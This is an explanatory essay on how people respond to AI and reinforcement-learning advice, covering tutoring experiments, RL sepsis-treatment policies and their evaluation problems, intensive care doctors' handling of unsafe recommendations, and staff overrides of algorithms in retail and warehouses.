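Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the group without AI during practice and 17% worse in the exam. Anyone who judged the tools by practice scores would have concluded that both helped students learn. Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam results.

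Bastani and colleagues conclude that students with GPT Base were mainly copying its answers. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and its arithmetic errors, which they should have been able to spot, hurt their practice scores about as much as its logic errors. The students also did not seem to learn its mistakes. GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, but when it tended to make logic errors on a practice problem, students did not do significantly worse on the matching exam problem.

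GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but it had both hints and correct solutions, so we can't tell from the experiment which made the difference. The exam also came at the end of the same 90-minute session, so it provides little evidence of what students remembered weeks later.

Researchers and teachers wrote the instructions for GPT Tutor, and nobody rewarded the model for students' exam results, so the experiment did not test a teaching policy trained by RL. The experiment shows that help can leave people worse off than no help, but not what would happen if an adviser were rewarded for how well people did without its help.

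### What kind of advice teaches?

A later trial addresses that question more directly. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues used a planning algorithm to choose practice problems in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. The algorithm estimates each student's starting level, ceiling and speed of learning from their attempts and their chats with an AI tutor. It then simulates many sequences of easier and harder problems, picks the next problem from the best sequence, and updates its estimates after the student tries it.

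All students had the same AI tutor, which was told to withhold answers until a student had made a serious effort. The researchers randomly assigned students to problems chosen by the algorithm or to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the personalised sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in a final exam taken without AI. This modest gain would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, notes that the students had volunteered and that those new to Python gained more. Because both groups had the tutor, the gain comes from the choice of problems, and the trial did not test whether the tutor itself helped.

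The best-supported advice for a designer is therefore to make people attempt the work before they can get the answer. The Turkish experiment gives strong evidence that unrestricted answers can harm learning, at least over a single session, but no evidence that holding them back produces more learning than ordinary study. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found a possible gain when students practised with AI help until they had mastered the material. But the gain on a delayed test was only marginally significant and was mostly on material they had practised.

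The case for general rules, or for adding a reason to an exact instruction, is more tentative because it rests mainly on one experiment with small groups and a simulated car. Even if the effect is real, broad advice has a drawback. In that experiment, it lowered scores by about 0.06 points in a round with advice and raised them by about 0.15 in a round without advice when traffic had changed. On those figures, broad advice would be better overall only if drivers had to manage alone in changed conditions in more than about two of every seven rounds. A taxi driver whose adviser almost never fails would do better with exact instructions, though he would be less prepared if it did fail.

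## What happens when professionals receive such advice?

Researchers have used RL to work out advice for intensive care doctors, and have run separate experiments on how these doctors respond to advice. People who steer a simulated electric car have only just learned the task and lose a few points for a mistake, whereas these doctors have years of training, are responsible for their patients' lives, and can examine the patient as well as read the chart.

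Much of this work is about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall dangerously low, and doctors raise it with fluids given through a vein and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about the best balance between the two. They also have to adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes, so each decision affects the next, as it does for the taxi driver.

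### Learning doses from old records

An agent can't learn by trying doses on patients and seeing who dies. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, therefore trained theirs on decisions that doctors had already made. They used records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at one American teaching hospital, and built the AI Clinician in five steps:

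1. Divide each patient's record into four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours, with 48 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results.
2. Group similar blocks into 750 states.
3. Sort the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Estimate from the records where each action tends to lead from each state.
5. Reward survival for 90 days and penalise death, on a scale from −100 to 100, and find the policy with the highest expected reward.

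The researchers then applied the policy to records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. But none of the doctors had seen the advice, so the researchers could only estimate what would have happened if they had followed it.

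### Why records are a poor test

Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but half of them are frail, which a doctor can see at the bedside and the database leaves out. Frail patients die 40% of the time and the others 10%, whatever the dose. Doctors tend to give frail patients the high dose. (The numbers are invented.)

| Dose | Frail patients | Other patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
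| High | 40 | 10 | 17 of 50 |
| Low | 10 | 40 | 8 of 50 |

An agent trained on these records would learn that the low dose halves the risk of death, although the dose has no effect on that risk. More records of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

It is also hard to find patients whose treatment resembles what the policy recommends. Komorowski and colleagues used *weighted importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have:

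value = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Gᵢ is the total reward for patient i. For each decision, we divide the probability that the policy would choose the dose the patient got by the probability that doctors would choose it in that state. The weight wᵢ is the product of these ratios.

Doctors who choose a dose every four hours make 18 decisions in three days. If a policy recommends one exact dose at each decision, and doctors give that dose half the time, only one patient in 262,144 receives the recommended treatment throughout. Among 79,073 admissions, the expected number of such patients is 0.3. Evaluators can also count near matches, but their estimate of the policy's performance may still depend on a handful of patients.

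The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the advice is weaker evidence than it seems. Doctors' vasopressor doses were close to the AI Clinician's 58% of the time. But doctors gave no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the AI Clinician recommended none 70% of the time, so both must have chosen none at least 53% of the time. Most of the matches were therefore periods without the drug, and patients who don't need a vasopressor are usually less ill.

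Survival is also an incomplete reward. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that sepsis is sometimes the natural end of a long illness, and that counting every death as a failure biases models towards more aggressive treatment. They add that past decisions shape the outcomes in the records. If doctors expect a patient to die and stop treatment, the death appears to confirm their expectation, whether or not they were right. Komorowski also led the AI Clinician study, which gives this criticism some weight.

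One response is to reward the agent for more than survival. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) combine factors that contribute to death with indicators from treatment guidelines in the reward. Such a reward gives the agent more frequent feedback, but designers must decide how much each part should count.

### When to start a second drug

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) uses a mixed reward of this kind for the narrower question of when to start a second drug. Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add another, vasopressin, but have little evidence on when to do so. The trained policy decides every hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combines survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate,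 organ failure and the norepinephrine dose.

They developed the policy with records of 3,608 patients in California and tested it on those of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

| | What doctors did | What the policy recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who start vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time, in µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |

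When doctors acted as the policy recommended, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. For someone with a 40% risk of dying, that would mean a risk of about 35%.

The figure describes an association in old records, not lives saved by the policy. CHEST Physician's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, makes the association sound causal. In the article, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah points out that the study doesn't show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

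Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. The association lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1, the value for no difference.

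Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that an unrecorded factor could explain the study's whole result if it changed both the treatment and the outcome by about 46%. They suggest antibiotics, or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection, as possible factors. They also object to the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so that 20 hourly reductions would offset a death if the discount is ignored.

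The policy did better than three simple rules, but Murray and colleagues consider those rules clinically irrelevant. One rule waited until the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, whereas a threshold of 0.25 would be closer to current guidelines. Murray and colleagues also compare the result with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Together, those trials suggest a 5% lower risk of death, but the confidence interval includes no effect. Better timing might produce a larger benefit than the trials found, but records alone can't establish that.

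### What doctors do with the advice

Even a policy that recommends excellent doses helps only if it changes what doctors prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested whether the AI Clinician's recommendations changed the prescriptions of 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor chose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients on a computer, with the first four as practice. The other 12 were divided among four conditions. In one, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation.

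The researchers compared prescriptions for the same patient across conditions. The figures give the average difference from prescriptions based on the patient's data alone.

| Additional information | Fluid, in ml/hour | Vasopressor, in µg/kg/min |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice had a significant effect on the doses doctors chose for both drugs, with or without an explanation, while seeing other doctors' doses did not. But the measure ignores the direction of the difference between doses, so even two groups of doctors who saw the same information would show some shift. The advice also differed in form as well as source, because the AI gave one dose for each drug and the information on other doctors showed a range.

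Explanations made no substantial difference. They listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the state assigned by the AI Clinician. This showed doctors why the system had grouped the patient with certain others, but not why it recommended a particular dose for that group, and the explanation would have been the same if the policy had recommended a different dose.

Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 1.97 on average, and less senior doctors rated it at 2.22. Doctors who found the explanations more useful did not follow the advice more closely, so a hospital could not use such ratings to judge how much the explanations influence prescriptions.

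Doctors' prescriptions varied more than they did without advice when the AI recommended more than doctors usually gave, and varied less when it recommended less. Since nobody knows the right dose for these patients, the study can show that the advice influenced doctors, but not whether they prescribed better.

### Would doctors stop dangerous advice?

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors can recognise bad advice. They needed recommendations that were clearly unsafe, so they wrote the advice themselves and presented it as coming from an AI tool. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

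Each doctor assessed six patients, prescribed doses, saw the advice and could then revise the prescription. For two of the patients the advice was unsafe, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for someone with high blood pressure and leaking heart valves. According to the companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. Participants also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

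| | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |

The abstract's 92% figure for unsafe advice includes doctors who asked for a second opinion without stopping the treatment, on the assumption that a senior colleague would have stopped it.

These doctors told good advice from bad far better than the people who judged hotel reviews in the Delft study, but they would still have let about 13 dangerous treatments go ahead and stopped about 44 safe ones. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may make doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they are. A dose only somewhat too high would be harder to notice.

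The screen offered four kinds of explanation, including a sentence on how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than those of the alternatives. Eye tracking of 19 doctors showed that they looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations or return more often to the chart or monitor. They may have recognised the danger from the dose alone, which they could not do with a less obvious error.

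Colleagues also influenced some decisions. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had intended to stop the treatment then let it go ahead. Junior doctors were much more likely than senior ones to ask for a second opinion (70% versus 28%), so how well they handle bad advice may depend on whether a senior colleague is available.

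### Evidence from actual use

No patient received treatment in either experiment, so neither can show whether the advice benefits patients.

In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues wrote that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. Murray and colleagues note that the vasopressin study, like most work on AI tools in critical care, reports no prospective use. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* says the study's researchers plan to try the policy in real clinical settings.

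*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial of two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin. Hospitals encourage doctors to start it at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min, though doctors can decide otherwise. The trial can test whether starting earlier helps, but not whether an RL adviser chooses the right moment for each patient.

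Prospective trials of RL have taken place elsewhere in medicine. Festor and colleagues cite a proof-of-concept trial on blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes, and Kalimouttou and colleagues cite one that used RL to personalise messages about taking medication. However, putting a system into use does not show that it helps. In December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital introduced an AI system for insulin doses that uses deep learning but may not use RL. When eight clinicians tried it on the records of 40 patients, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* found only a slight improvement, which was not statistically significant.

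Businesses have run larger experiments on what happens when staff override a machine's recommendations. Their tools may not have been trained with RL, so the results are evidence of how professionals use advice, not of how good RL policies are.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts that let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they increased it at some stages of a product's life cycle. A ban on overrides would therefore also have prevented some good decisions.

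George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests dividing the work differently. Buyers would use their knowledge of the market to choose which products to stock, and the algorithm would distribute the stock among the shops. The buyers would not have to review every recommendation.

At Alibaba's warehouses, an optimisation algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower overall. The researchers distinguish cases where the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution from cases where the worker can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly, for example when the items fit only in one precise arrangement.

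This is the study that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite for a 4.5% saving in packing time. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the original algorithm or to one that changed the instructions when it predicted that workers would switch to a larger box. Workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of the targeted packages under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the original. The time saving was measured in use and came from adjusting the advice to the people who carry it out, which is consistent with the adherence model.

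In *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe two experiments at the online retailer Zalando, covering more than 700,000 products. They blocked some of the staff's attempts to override the algorithm's prices. To limit the business risk, the first experiment blocked only overrides that a forecast had marked as likely to do badly, so it can't show whether a typical override helps or harms.

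### When is an override correct?

Experts have good reason to override the advice if they know something that would change it. Suppose an adviser for sepsis has no data on leaking heart valves, which affect one in ten patients in a certain state. The table gives invented chances of survival.

| | Higher dose | Lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a leak (90%) | 82% | 74% |
| Patients with a leak (10%) | 50% | 70% |
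| All patients | 78.8% | 73.6% |

The adviser recommends the higher dose, which is the better choice for anyone who can't tell which patients have a leak. A doctor who overrides the adviser only for those patients raises average survival to 80.8%. A doctor who distrusts the adviser and always gives the lower dose reduces average survival to 73.6%.

Overriding the advice gains 20 percentage points if the patient has a leak and loses 8 if not. By the same calculation as for when advice helps, overriding is worthwhile if the probability of a leak is above about 29%, so the doctor doesn't have to be certain.

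However, the doctor's information must be something the adviser hasn't already used. Low blood pressure, for example, is a weak reason to override a policy that already accounts for it. Doctors could judge this more easily if the screen listed the information the adviser lacks. For the vasopressin policy, that list would include the source of the infection.

Experts can also know more than an adviser that has little relevant experience. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved on forecasts by overriding them selectively when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Overrides did harm when the managers gave in to pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives. An override rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so an organisation that wants to learn from overrides has to record the reasons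 for them and compare the results.

Sometimes a doctor should reject the adviser's recommendation even when its forecast is right. For example, a policy rewarded for survival at 90 days may correctly predict that aggressive treatment gives a dying patient the best chance of living that long, and recommend it even though the patient has asked to be kept comfortable.
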